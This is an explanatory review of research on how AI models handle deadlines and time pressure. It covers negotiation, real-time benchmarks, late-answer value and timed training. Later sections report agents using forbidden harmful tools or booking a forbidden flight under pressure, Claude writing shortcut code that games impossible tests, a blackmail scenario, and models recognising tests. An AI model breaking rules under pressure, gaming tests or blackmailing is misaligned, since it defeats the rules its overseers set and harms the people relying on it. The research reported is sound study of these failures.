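With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT in November 2025, 12 of 300 pairs of agents (4%) reached a deal when they knew only the deadline, compared with 97 of 300 (32%) when they saw the time left. The countdown barely changed the offers or the number of words, but the odds that an agent accepted an offer of the same value under the same deadline were 6.4 times higher.

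The model could negotiate well enough. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the deadline with a limit of five to nine messages, 98% to 100% of the pairs reached a deal. The timed pairs that knew only the deadline exchanged 6.7 messages on average, though nearly all the pairs limited to five messages had reached a deal. But a turn limit is easier to plan for, because each message uses one turn, however long it is.

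Three follow-ups complicate the obvious explanation, that the agents lost track of time and the countdown corrected them. In the first, each message reminded the agent that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency, but didn't give the time left. This produced more deals than the countdown did, so knowledge of the exact time left can't have been all the agents lacked. They also had to decide to settle as time ran short, and the reminder prompted them to do that. The measure favours such a reminder because it counts any deal as a success.

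In one of the other two follow-ups, the harness repeated the total time at every turn, and in the other it prompted the agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves before acting. Sehgal and colleagues reran the two original conditions alongside each follow-up because the models behind commercial services change. The table gives the share of pairs that reached a deal.

| Model and follow-up | Deadline stated once | With the follow-up | With the countdown |
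|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, total repeated | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, total repeated | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, total repeated | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1, own estimate | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest, own estimate | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, own estimate | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time itself than when it was given a countdown. Speech used up time at a known rate of 150 words a minute, so the model could calculate most of the elapsed time from the length of the conversation, but it didn't do so until prompted. The same instruction made GPT-5-mini's results worse. When speech didn't use up time, it reached a deal in 95% to 98% of negotiations if given only the deadline, and in 21% to 60% if it also had to estimate the time.

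The countdown raised the number of deals for most of the other models too, but only five of ten model configurations showed a statistically reliable gain. Several reached almost no deals with or without it. GPT-5 wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning per message, so its pairs ran out of time after two or three messages, and knowing how much time was left could not have helped them much. All of these models date from 2025.

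### Three clocks

*Realtime-Bench*, by Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), tests models in situations that keep changing while they reason. It has 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction without bidding over $3,600, and 20 games, such as steering a snake to five apples. The model can see a new screenshot every second and replies with one action at a time. If it is still reasoning when new screenshots arrive, it misses them.

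The researchers tested 12 models. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 44% of tasks in its best run. At high effort it averaged 42.7% over three runs and completed 36% of the tasks all three times. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or any version of Gemini 4.

To find out how much of the difficulty comes from time, Tang and colleagues ran six of the models under three clocks:

- **Wall clock.** The task advances in real time, so every delay counts, including slow servers.
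- **Paused clock.** The task stands still while the model reasons, so thinking costs no time.
- **Token clock.** The task advances by one second for every 64 tokens the model writes. A decision that takes *n* tokens takes effect *n*/64 seconds after the screenshot it responds to, however fast the hardware is. At 640 tokens the delay is ten seconds.

Claude Opus 5 completed these shares of the tasks:

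| Clock | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | 62% | 70% |
| Token | 44% | 30% |
| Wall | 18% | 14% |

At high effort, Opus 5 failed 30% of the tasks even with the clock paused, for reasons other than the time it spent reasoning. Its score fell 40 points when the clock advanced with each token it generated. It fell another 16 points under the wall clock, which includes delays that a token count leaves out, such as waiting for a server, reading the input and writing more slowly than 64 tokens a second. The split between these two losses depends on the token rate chosen. At low effort, Opus 5 scored 30% when the clock advanced one second for every 32 tokens and 56% when it advanced one second for every 128.

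The table also shows how reasoning effort affected scores under each clock. With the clock paused, high effort helped all six models. Under the token clock, it lowered Opus 5's score by 14 points but raised Kimi K3's by 12. Each task counts for two points, so small differences mean little. Tang and colleagues call the effect under the wall clock mixed, partly because Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rose from 6% to 8% at high effort. But that comparison uses only the first run, and over all three runs the model did worse at high effort (10.7% against 13.3%). Of the nine models with two effort settings, six did worse at high effort over the three runs, and the other three gained at most 1.3 points.

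GPT-6 Astra also served as a judge and assigned one main cause to each of 2,326 failures under the wall clock. It put 41% down to timing:

- In 19% the model reasoned for too long. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit, then kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds over its first move.
- In 13% it acted when it should have waited, or the reverse.
- In 9% it missed a change on the screen.

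The true share may be higher, because another 21% were unfinished attempts without a more specific cause, and the judge was instructed to put failures due to slow servers in that group.

Speed alone is not enough, though. The decision model Jev took under half a second per action but completed only 12% of the tasks. The tasks it completed were all web tasks, because it can't read screenshots.

Tang and colleagues also had 27 people try the tasks with a mouse and keyboard. They completed 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model, but only 7.3% of the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, which explains much of people's lead in games. The web tasks have long, unfamiliar rules, which a model can take in faster than a person. Weighted by the number of tasks of each kind, people's overall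 score is about 33%, which is lower than GPT-6 Astra's even though the model acts much more slowly.

Counting time by the token is one way to keep server load from affecting a score. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, instead counts each turn as 30 simulated seconds, whatever the model writes. It cites an earlier benchmark, Gaia2, in which excluding the time spent writing raised one model's score on urgent tasks from 0% to 34.4%. Giving every turn the same length makes deadlines comparable between models, but a model that overthinks within a turn loses no extra time.

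### What a late answer is worth

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) shows that multiplying how often a model answers in time by the average quality of its answers can give a badly wrong estimate of the model's value under a deadline.

The setting is an automated laboratory, where a model has to decide whether to accept or reject a sample before the next step is due. If the answer is late, the harness rejects the sample as a fallback. The value *v* of an answer is its gain over this fallback, so answering "reject" adds nothing even when the answer is on time.

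Let π be the share of answers that are valid, meaning that the harness can carry them out. Among the valid answers, let *T* be 1 if the answer arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for an average. The on-time rate is πE[*T*], so the prediction is

predicted gain = πE[*T*] × E[*v*]

But the harness uses only the answers that arrive in time, so each answer's value has to be multiplied by its own *T* before averaging:

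delivered gain = πE[*Tv*]

The difference between E[*Tv*] and E[*T*]E[*v*] is the covariance of *T* and *v*, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The prediction is therefore too high by

*B* = πE[*T*]E[*v*] − πE[*Tv*] = −π Cov(*T*, *v*)

Now let *t* be the share of valid answers that arrive in time, and let *v*ₒₙ and *v*ₗₐₜₑ be the average values of the on-time and late ones. Then E[*Tv*] = *t* *v*ₒₙ, and E[*v*] = *t* *v*ₒₙ + (1 − *t*) *v*ₗₐₜₑ. Putting these into the formula gives

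*B* = π *t*(1 − *t*)(*v*ₗₐₜₑ − *v*ₒₙ)

In the paper's example, all answers are valid, half arrive in time, and the average gain is 0.2, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But the model is slowest on the cases where its answer helps most. On-time answers gain 0.05, and late ones would have gained 0.35 if they had arrived in time. The harness therefore receives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. The difference is 0.075, which matches the formula's 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3.

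The error disappears if late answers are worth as much as on-time ones, or if the answers are all on time or all late. It is largest when about half are late, which is likely when a builder chooses the most thorough setting that seems to fit the deadline.

### Claude Haiku under a deadline

Barazandeh and colleagues tested this on invented samples of optical fibre and quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles), for which they could calculate the exact probability *p* that a sample was good. Accepting a good sample gained 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting a sample scored 0, minus a negligible penalty. The expected score from accepting is 2*p* − 1, or 0.6 for a sample that is 80% likely to be good.

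One study compared two modes of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. Fast mode answered directly, while thinking mode could reason first at low effort. With a 60-second limit, thinking mode earned 0.123 more points per decision than fast mode. With a 2.1-second limit, close to thinking mode's median response time, that advantage shrank to 0.005 points. Only 54.5% of thinking mode's answers arrived within the shorter limit, compared with 98.8% of fast mode's.

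In that experiment the model wrote new answers for each deadline, so the answers themselves may have changed. The researchers therefore collected one answer per mode to 1,200 new decisions, with a stated limit of 60 seconds, and worked out which ones a 2.1-second deadline would have discarded:

| Mode | On time | Mean gain, on time | Mean gain, late | Predicted gain | Delivered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
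| Fast | 96.3% | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Thinking | 45.3% | 0.051 | 0.251 | 0.073 | 0.023 |

The predicted value for thinking mode was 1.5 times that for fast mode, but thinking mode delivered less than half as much as fast mode. Its late answers were worth five times as much as its on-time ones. Of the on-time answers, 96% had used no reasoning, so they were effectively fast-mode answers. Answers with more than 400 tokens of reasoning gained 0.526 on average, but none arrived within 2.1 seconds.

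Part of the error comes from lumping easy and hard decisions together. When the researchers made the prediction separately for groups of similar decisions, the predicted benefit of thinking fell to 0.047, still twice the actual benefit. The deadline discards valuable late answers, but the researchers can't tell whether the extra reasoning made them valuable or the valuable cases took longer.

A repeat on 300 new decisions confirmed that the prediction overstates thinking's advantage. This time, though, thinking delivered slightly more than fast mode, by a margin that could be chance. With a different fallback, in which a late answer led to accepting the sample, the prediction understated thinking's advantage at deadlines of 4 and 6 seconds.

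Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, did not show the effect clearly. Its advantage from thinking grew by 0.015 between 2.1 and 60 seconds, with an interval from −0.013 to 0.045, which is consistent with either no effect or a modest one. Sonnet's fast mode was already about as good as Haiku with thinking, which may have left little room for thinking to help.

A comparison of several models on equal numbers of easy, conflicting and hard decisions suggests that stronger models lose value under a deadline because they answer too late. Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 2.8 seconds on easy decisions and 7.8 seconds on hard ones. Its answers were worth 0.454 per decision when all of them counted, but 0.047 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Sonnet in fast mode had the highest value at that deadline, 0.284 per decision.

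A builder who uses the wrong formula may still choose the right model. When Barazandeh and colleagues chose models with both methods, the results differed in only 4 of 42 combinations of deadline and sample value, and none of those differences was statistically clear. Using the wrong formula mainly causes builders to misjudge how much the chosen model will deliver.

### When the server is busy

Some of the delay is unrelated to the question. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics chip and sent it 8 or 56 requests at once, with a 45-second deadline.

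| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 140 tokens a second | 438 tokens a second |
| Speed of each thinking answer | 35.8 tokens a second | 17.4 tokens a second |
| Mean wait before the first token | 2.1 seconds | 10.0 seconds |
| Mean arrival of a thinking answer | 39.4 seconds | 87.4 seconds |
| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

The chip's total output, the usual measure of a server, was three times as high under the heavier load, but only one of 72 thinking answers met the deadline. The deadline left room for about 1,500 tokens with 8 requests (35.8 × 42.9) and about 600 with 56 (17.4 × 35). The median thinking answer under the heavier load had about 1,260 tokens. Fast answers had only seven tokens, and all arrived in time.

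Real laboratories would rarely send 56 requests at once. The researchers used bursts because steadier traffic in the no-thinking mode had not fully loaded the chip. Delays can also arise before a request is sent. In one Haiku study that started the clock when the measurement became available, preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, and nearly every answer missed the 2.1-second deadline in both modes. A builder who tests a model alone on an idle server and times only its reply will underestimate how often it is late.

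### Keeping an answer ready

A harness can request a fast answer and a thoughtful one at the same time, then use the fast one only if the thoughtful one doesn't arrive in time. Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers and found that it beat the better single mode by 0.0077 points per decision, averaged over five deadlines. It cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone, and a live trial was inconclusive. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests a similar approach in games, with an agent that runs quick reactions and slower planning side by side. As the games became harder and faster, this agent did better than agents with only one of the two. A harness can also force an answer shortly before the deadline, which provides a similar fallback if the model has already done some useful reasoning.

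### Telling the model the time

The negotiation study suggests telling models at every turn how much time is left, since this helped most of them. A clock that the model has to check is less reliable, because the model may read it without acting on it.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, set up conversations in which a user books, for example, a health check for 6 May, then returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The agents regularly looked up the date, and some even noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for it. This mistake disappeared when the harness supplied an explicit statement that the date had passed. The agents then often assumed that the user had attended, although nothing in the record showed this. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports a related error in 18 models,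 which often failed to consider how much time had passed between messages when deciding whether to rely on old results or fetch new ones.

So it is better for the harness to do the calculation and give the model the conclusion. For a negotiator, "there is time for one more message" might work better than "40 seconds left", though Sehgal and colleagues did not test that wording.

Siavoshian and colleagues fed the elapsed seconds directly into a small model's internal calculations instead of supplying the time as text. After training, the model chose the right action, such as refreshing expired data, 93% of the time, compared with 99% for a model trained with a timestamp in the prompt. The hidden signal's advantage is that a user can't alter it, but Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple deadline checks, which don't need a model.

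### Training with a clock

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, argue that models should learn to manage time themselves. They gave Qwen3-8B a timer tool and trained it in two stages. It first imitated solutions that a larger model had written under various time limits. Then it practised by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high reward. The reward depended on the time *t* that the model took and the limit *T*:

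- A late answer earned nothing, even if it was right.
- An answer in time but wrong earned a small fixed reward.
- An answer in time and right earned more, plus a bonus that grew with *t*/*T*, so the model gained by using the time available.

In one example, the trained model had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. It checked the timer after 0.54 seconds, solved the problem, checked again at 1.36 seconds and answered.

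The researchers then gave each model three quarters of the time it normally took on each question and counted how often it finished:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| After imitation | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Imitation, then practice without a time limit | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Imitation, then practice with the timed reward | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

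Most of the improvement came from imitation. The timed reward added 6.6 points on AIME, which is two problems in 30, and nothing on MATH. Practice without a time limit undid most of the gain on AIME and all of it on MATH, so a model may lose the skill if its later training ignores time. On AIME, the share of answers finished in time rose by 23 points from the original model to the final one, but accuracy rose by less than 7.

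Ma and colleagues also found that the best model size depends on how fast its tools respond. In a text adventure game where actions took effect immediately, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions within 50 to 120 seconds because it could try more actions. When each action took about 50 seconds, all the models got roughly the same number of turns, and the largest did best.

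### Working for a set time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether current agents can control how long they run. They asked three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a set time, between about a minute and 60 hours. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to automated research. Each agent could check a clock. A run counted as on time if its length was within 5% of the time requested.

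| Agent | On time | Early | Late | How much longer it ran when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1 mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran short deadlines and stopped early on long ones, except in open-ended work where there was always more to improve. The gap between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers swapped the models' harnesses.

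Astra was punctual partly because it filled spare time. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, it rechecked earlier work in 74 and sat idle after apparently finishing in 14. Nearly two thirds of the tasks got the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest.

An agent that stops early fails a request to work for an hour but can still meet a deadline an hour away. The late column is therefore the relevant one for deadlines, and the three agents differ much less there. Most of Astra's overruns were small, but a small overrun is enough to trigger a fallback.

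An agent that can keep to a given time may still be unable to forecast accurately how long it will need. When the researchers asked for forecasts and then let the agents run without a limit, Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, Fable's by 2.6 and Sol's by 3.8, and most were too high. A harness that rejects every task whose forecast exceeds its deadline would therefore reject many that the agent could have finished in time.

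## When the prompt only says that time is short

When a user writes "hurry, I need this in five minutes" but the model's real limits stay the same, any change in the answer comes from the wording. On ordinary questions the change is usually small. But in several experiments, agents that had to choose between finishing a job and obeying a rule broke rules much more often when they received messages about deadlines and losses, although the messages were not always the only cause.

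### Answering a user in a hurry

In one experiment in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, six open-weight models answered 2,017 questions on common sense, school maths and graduate-level science, with and without an added plea such as "Please give me the answer quickly!!!" The plea shortened answers on average by 10.6% for common sense, 8.4% for maths and 5.5% for science.

Accuracy on the first two sets changed by less than a point. On the science questions it rose for all six models, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. The researchers suggest that urgency cut out needless exploration, but the model that gained most shortened its science answers by only 0.8%, so shorter answers can hardly explain its gain. The science set has only about 200 questions, so a 4-point gain is about eight questions. Both versions of the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which probably protected accuracy better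 than asking for only the answer would have.

The blog post *Does Claude get desperate when it's running out of tokens?* describes a small test in which the prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had about 500 tokens left, though nothing enforced this limit. Claude completed all five kinds of coding and research task correctly every time, just as it did without the message. On the task that asked for a plan before the code, the plan became about 35% shorter relative to the code. The test could have missed a small loss of quality, because Claude scored perfectly in both conditions and the scoring only searched the output for expected patterns. Still, a real cap of 250 tokens, which the prompt did not mention, did far more damage, cutting off 82% of replies.

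Urgent wording can also change what a model decides. In tests by Sehgal and colleagues, it led negotiating agents to close more deals, which counted as success. But in other tasks, the quickest way to finish may break the rules.

### Twelve messages of rising pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models jobs in simulated workplaces where a shortcut would be dangerous. The jobs involved computer security, biology, chemistry, or an AI system's ability to copy itself and gain resources. All the tools were harmless stand-ins.

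Each agent had a safe tool and a harmful one, either of which could supposedly finish its task. The instructions forbade using the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The experimenters made the safe tool fail every time, with an error message that attributed the failure to the server rather than the agent's request. An agent could therefore finish only by breaking the rule, and the right response was to keep trying the safe tool or give up.

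The agent first had up to 12 turns without pressure. If it had not used the forbidden tool by then, it received a message urging it to finish and had up to 12 more turns. This cycle could repeat through 12 increasingly intense messages. The first messages were automated notices, and later ones came from increasingly senior people, up to executives and board members. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: lack of time, financial loss, scarce computing resources, threats to the agent's future, offers of more power, or hints that nobody was checking.

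The time messages combined five elements: the deadline, the cost of delay, the stated urgency, the resources assigned to the task and how often someone checked on progress. The deadlines never ended a run. At the mildest setting, the deadline was more than six months away and checks were monthly. At the harshest, the deadline was less than an hour away, delay threatened over 95% of operations, and checks came every second.

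On average, the models chose the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the messages. With time pressure alone, the figure was 46.4%. The averages for the other five kinds ranged from 42.8% to 49.0%, so deadlines were about as effective as anything else. The models differed much more:

| Model | No pressure | All kinds of pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
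| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% |

When the experimenters asked the models whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they used it. Models that used it anyway most often justified this by the importance of the task, and many cited the pressure. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name, with the same warning about its effects, raised the average from 46.9% to 64.2% and o4-mini's figure from 15.8% to 59.3%.

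### Pressure or repetition

The two averages do not isolate the effect of pressure, because a pressured run also gives the model many more chances to break the rule. The unpressured score covers one stage of up to 12 turns. The pressured score covers 13 stages and counts a failure at any of them. If a model had the same chance *p* of using the forbidden tool at every stage, whatever the messages said, its total would be

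1 − (1 − *p*)¹³

For GPT-4o, *p* is 4.7%, so the formula gives 46.5%, close to the 46.1% that Sehwag and colleagues measured. For o3 the formula gives 25%, well above the measured 10.5%. The formula overstates the effect of repetition, because a model that refuses once in a scenario will probably refuse in it again. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash scored clearly higher than the formula predicts, at 77.8% against a predicted 39%.

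The timing of the failures is better evidence that the messages had some effect. If models failed only because they had repeated chances to, each stage should produce fewer failures than the one before, since fewer runs would remain that had not already failed. Yet half of the models failed more often just after the first message than before it. For o3, 20% of all failures came before any message and 35% just after the first. That message was also the mildest of the 12, so being told again to finish the job may have mattered more than the urgency. A control run with 12 neutral reminders would help separate the two effects.

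### When the rules rule out success

Pressure can also come from the task. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) gives a travel example in which a user urgently needs to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the agent must not book flights. The agent searches the railway timetables and finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late. After more failed searches, it decides to "book a flight as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent also finds no permitted route, but it tells the user so.

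This pair of runs is the most direct evidence that urgent wording can tip an agent into breaking a rule, but it is a single example. The main experiment covered travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario. At each step, a checker tested the agent's behaviour against every rule that applied, and the score is the average share of rules it followed. Under high pressure, all five models followed fewer rules:

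| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, planner isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | not reported |

The high-pressure tasks combined urgency with goals that the rules obstructed, so wording alone can't explain the whole drop. Jiang and Tang describe the drop as agents giving up safety to get the job done. That fits GPT-4o, whose task success rose from 0.609 to 0.690, and perhaps Llama, which gained slightly. The other three models followed fewer rules and also succeeded less often.

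Jiang and Tang also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because more capable models produce more convincing justifications for breaking rules. GPT-4o rated how far each model's reasoning justified getting around a rule, from 0 to 5. Qwen3-8B scored 1.6 and GPT-4o itself scored 4.6. But Llama, which scored 3.5, had the smallest drop in rule-following of all the models, while Qwen3-8B's drop was three times as large despite its low score. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan first made its drop slightly larger, 0.180 instead of 0.166, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

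The proposed remedy, pressure isolation, keeps the urgent messages and the run of tool failures out of view of the part of the agent that makes the plan. As the last column of the table shows, this recovered about 40% of the loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20% for Qwen3-32B and 10% for GPT-4o. Most of the loss remained, which suggests that the conflict between goal and rules did more harm than the urgency. Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions worked better than isolation for Qwen3-32B, raising its score under pressure to 0.409, but lowered GPT-4o's score to 0.511.

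### A pattern inside the model

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model in such situations. The Anthropic researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate". They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged them for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions, which left a characteristic pattern for each one, called an emotion vector. With these vectors, they could measure how strongly the "desperate" pattern appeared in the model's activations as it processed any other text.

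The pattern grew stronger in a coding session when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. It also grew stronger as Claude repeatedly failed a programming test that no legitimate solution could pass. One such test required a function to add up 100,000 numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a program could check the first few and then calculate the total with the standard formula for such a sequence. That program would pass the tests but give wrong sums for many other lists.

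To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened or weakened it while Claude worked on seven impossible tasks of this kind. Claude took such shortcuts about 5% of the time when they strongly suppressed the pattern and about 70% of the time when they strongly amplified it. The "calm" pattern had the opposite effect, with Claude taking shortcuts about 65% of the time when they suppressed it and about 10% when they amplified it. On the adding task, Claude took the shortcut in 30% of runs when neither pattern was altered.

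Amplifying "desperate" left no clear sign of emotion in Claude's text, so a user could not have detected it from the tone. Suppressing "calm" was easier to spot because Claude began to write things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

The experiment shows that the pattern can cause shortcuts, but the researchers set the pattern's strength by hand, so it doesn't show that an urgent message or a long session strengthens the pattern enough to cause them. The token example doesn't show this either, because it is one transcript.

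The work also does not show that Claude feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results do not imply any subjective experience. The same patterns appear when the model processes a user's or fictional character's emotions. They follow the emotion relevant to the next few words and do not last through a conversation as a person's mood does. Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, comments in *how emotions affect llms* that it is debatable whether such findings can teach us about biological brains.

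### Role-play and recognising a test

An agent given a safe tool that fails, a forbidden alternative and increasingly frantic messages from executives may break the rules because the scenario reads like a story in which someone does. It may also recognise that it is being tested. In either case, its behaviour might not predict what it would do in real use.

PropensityBench is open to this objection. Its 54 human reviewers judged whether the workplaces, tasks, tools and consequences made sense, but none of their ten questions concerned the pressure messages. Few real managers check on progress every second. Results can also depend on how the pressure is worded. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how pressure affected three small models' answers to factual questions. With twelve new wordings, the measured effect was on average 13 to 29 points smaller than with the original, depending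 on the model. PropensityBench is less vulnerable to this problem because it used separate messages for each of its 979 scenarios.

Sofroniew and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the model is only role-playing. A model does all its work by writing the part of an assistant, so whatever shapes that character also shapes the work. If an agent with real tools breaks a rule while playing a role, it has still broken the rule. This answers the claim that role-play is harmless, but it doesn't show how often real work resembles the scripted scenario.

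Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues gave an AI assistant the chance to blackmail an executive. They had to use an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the finished model recognised the test so often that it never resorted to blackmail. Contrived tests may therefore understate misbehaviour as well as exaggerate it. Jiang and Tang call their results a conservative lower bound, arguing that real stakes would add pressure. Real stakes could equally make a model more careful, and it isn't possible to tell from their experiments which would happen.

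*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them newer, in a more ordinary setting, as a purchasing assistant in a company chat. A regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. These suppliers charged nearly twice as much as the others and took at least seven days to deliver instead of two or three. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and added no pressure, ten of the models obeyed it every time, and the other two obeyed it in 96% and 83% of trials. Compliance broke down when employees invoked a deadline, a budget or their own authority.

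Okamoto and colleagues chose the chat format to make the models less likely to suspect a test. The scenario is still invented, and its deadline is more than a statement that time is short, because the permitted suppliers deliver later. But it involves no catastrophe or frantic board member, and requests like these are common in offices. The models' reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so a reviewer who read it could have caught most of them. Because the rule is so simple, ordinary code could also reject any order over $1,000 from an uncertified supplier, however urgent the request.

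## Why models guess, and how often

When a model doesn't have the answer to a question, because a limit cut its work short or because it never learned the fact, it can abstain or guess. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn.

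### How false answers arise in training

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to adjust its behavior. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads the model to make some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Their proof compares writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and false ones. Half of the statements come from the training text, and the other half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of plausible falsehoods. A model that sorts badly must be giving many falsehoods too much probability, so it will also write them. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

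share of false output ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − *V*/*N* − *δ*

The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off, and the paper argues that it is small after pretraining.

Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but would be useless at predicting text.

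The bound applies to a freshly pretrained model, and post-training can change what the model does when it is unsure. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, argued in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle remove hallucinations completely. The authors say it has not done so because of how developers score their models.

### When a guess pays

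Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, it earns *p* points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing therefore never lowers its expected score, and raises it whenever *p* is above 0.

Now let a wrong answer cost *k* points. The expected score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

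which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold *t*, the test has to set *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t*, which gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would set the threshold at two thirds.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
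|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A blind guess among four options is worth a quarter of a point on an ordinary test and costs 2 points on this one.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay credited to Claude, relays OpenAI's results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns apply different penalties to those results, in points per 100 questions:

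| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

On an ordinary leaderboard, o4-mini scores 2 points higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. But neither model was told about such a penalty, so the last column does not show how they would behave under it.

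Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which consist of hard academic questions, and SWE-bench, where a software repair either passes its tests or fails. The exception is WildBench, in which another model grades each reply from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower under the grading instructions than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose that established benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in each question. They doubt that separate hallucination tests will change much while the benchmarks companies compete on still reward guessing.

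### Doubts about the account

The arithmetic is sound, but it describes a test-taker who knows the rules and wants the highest score. The paper does not test whether scoring is the main reason real models guess, for example by training two copies of a model under different scoring rules. In its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI says that hallucinations persist "partly" because of the wrong incentives, and the evidence better supports this weaker claim.

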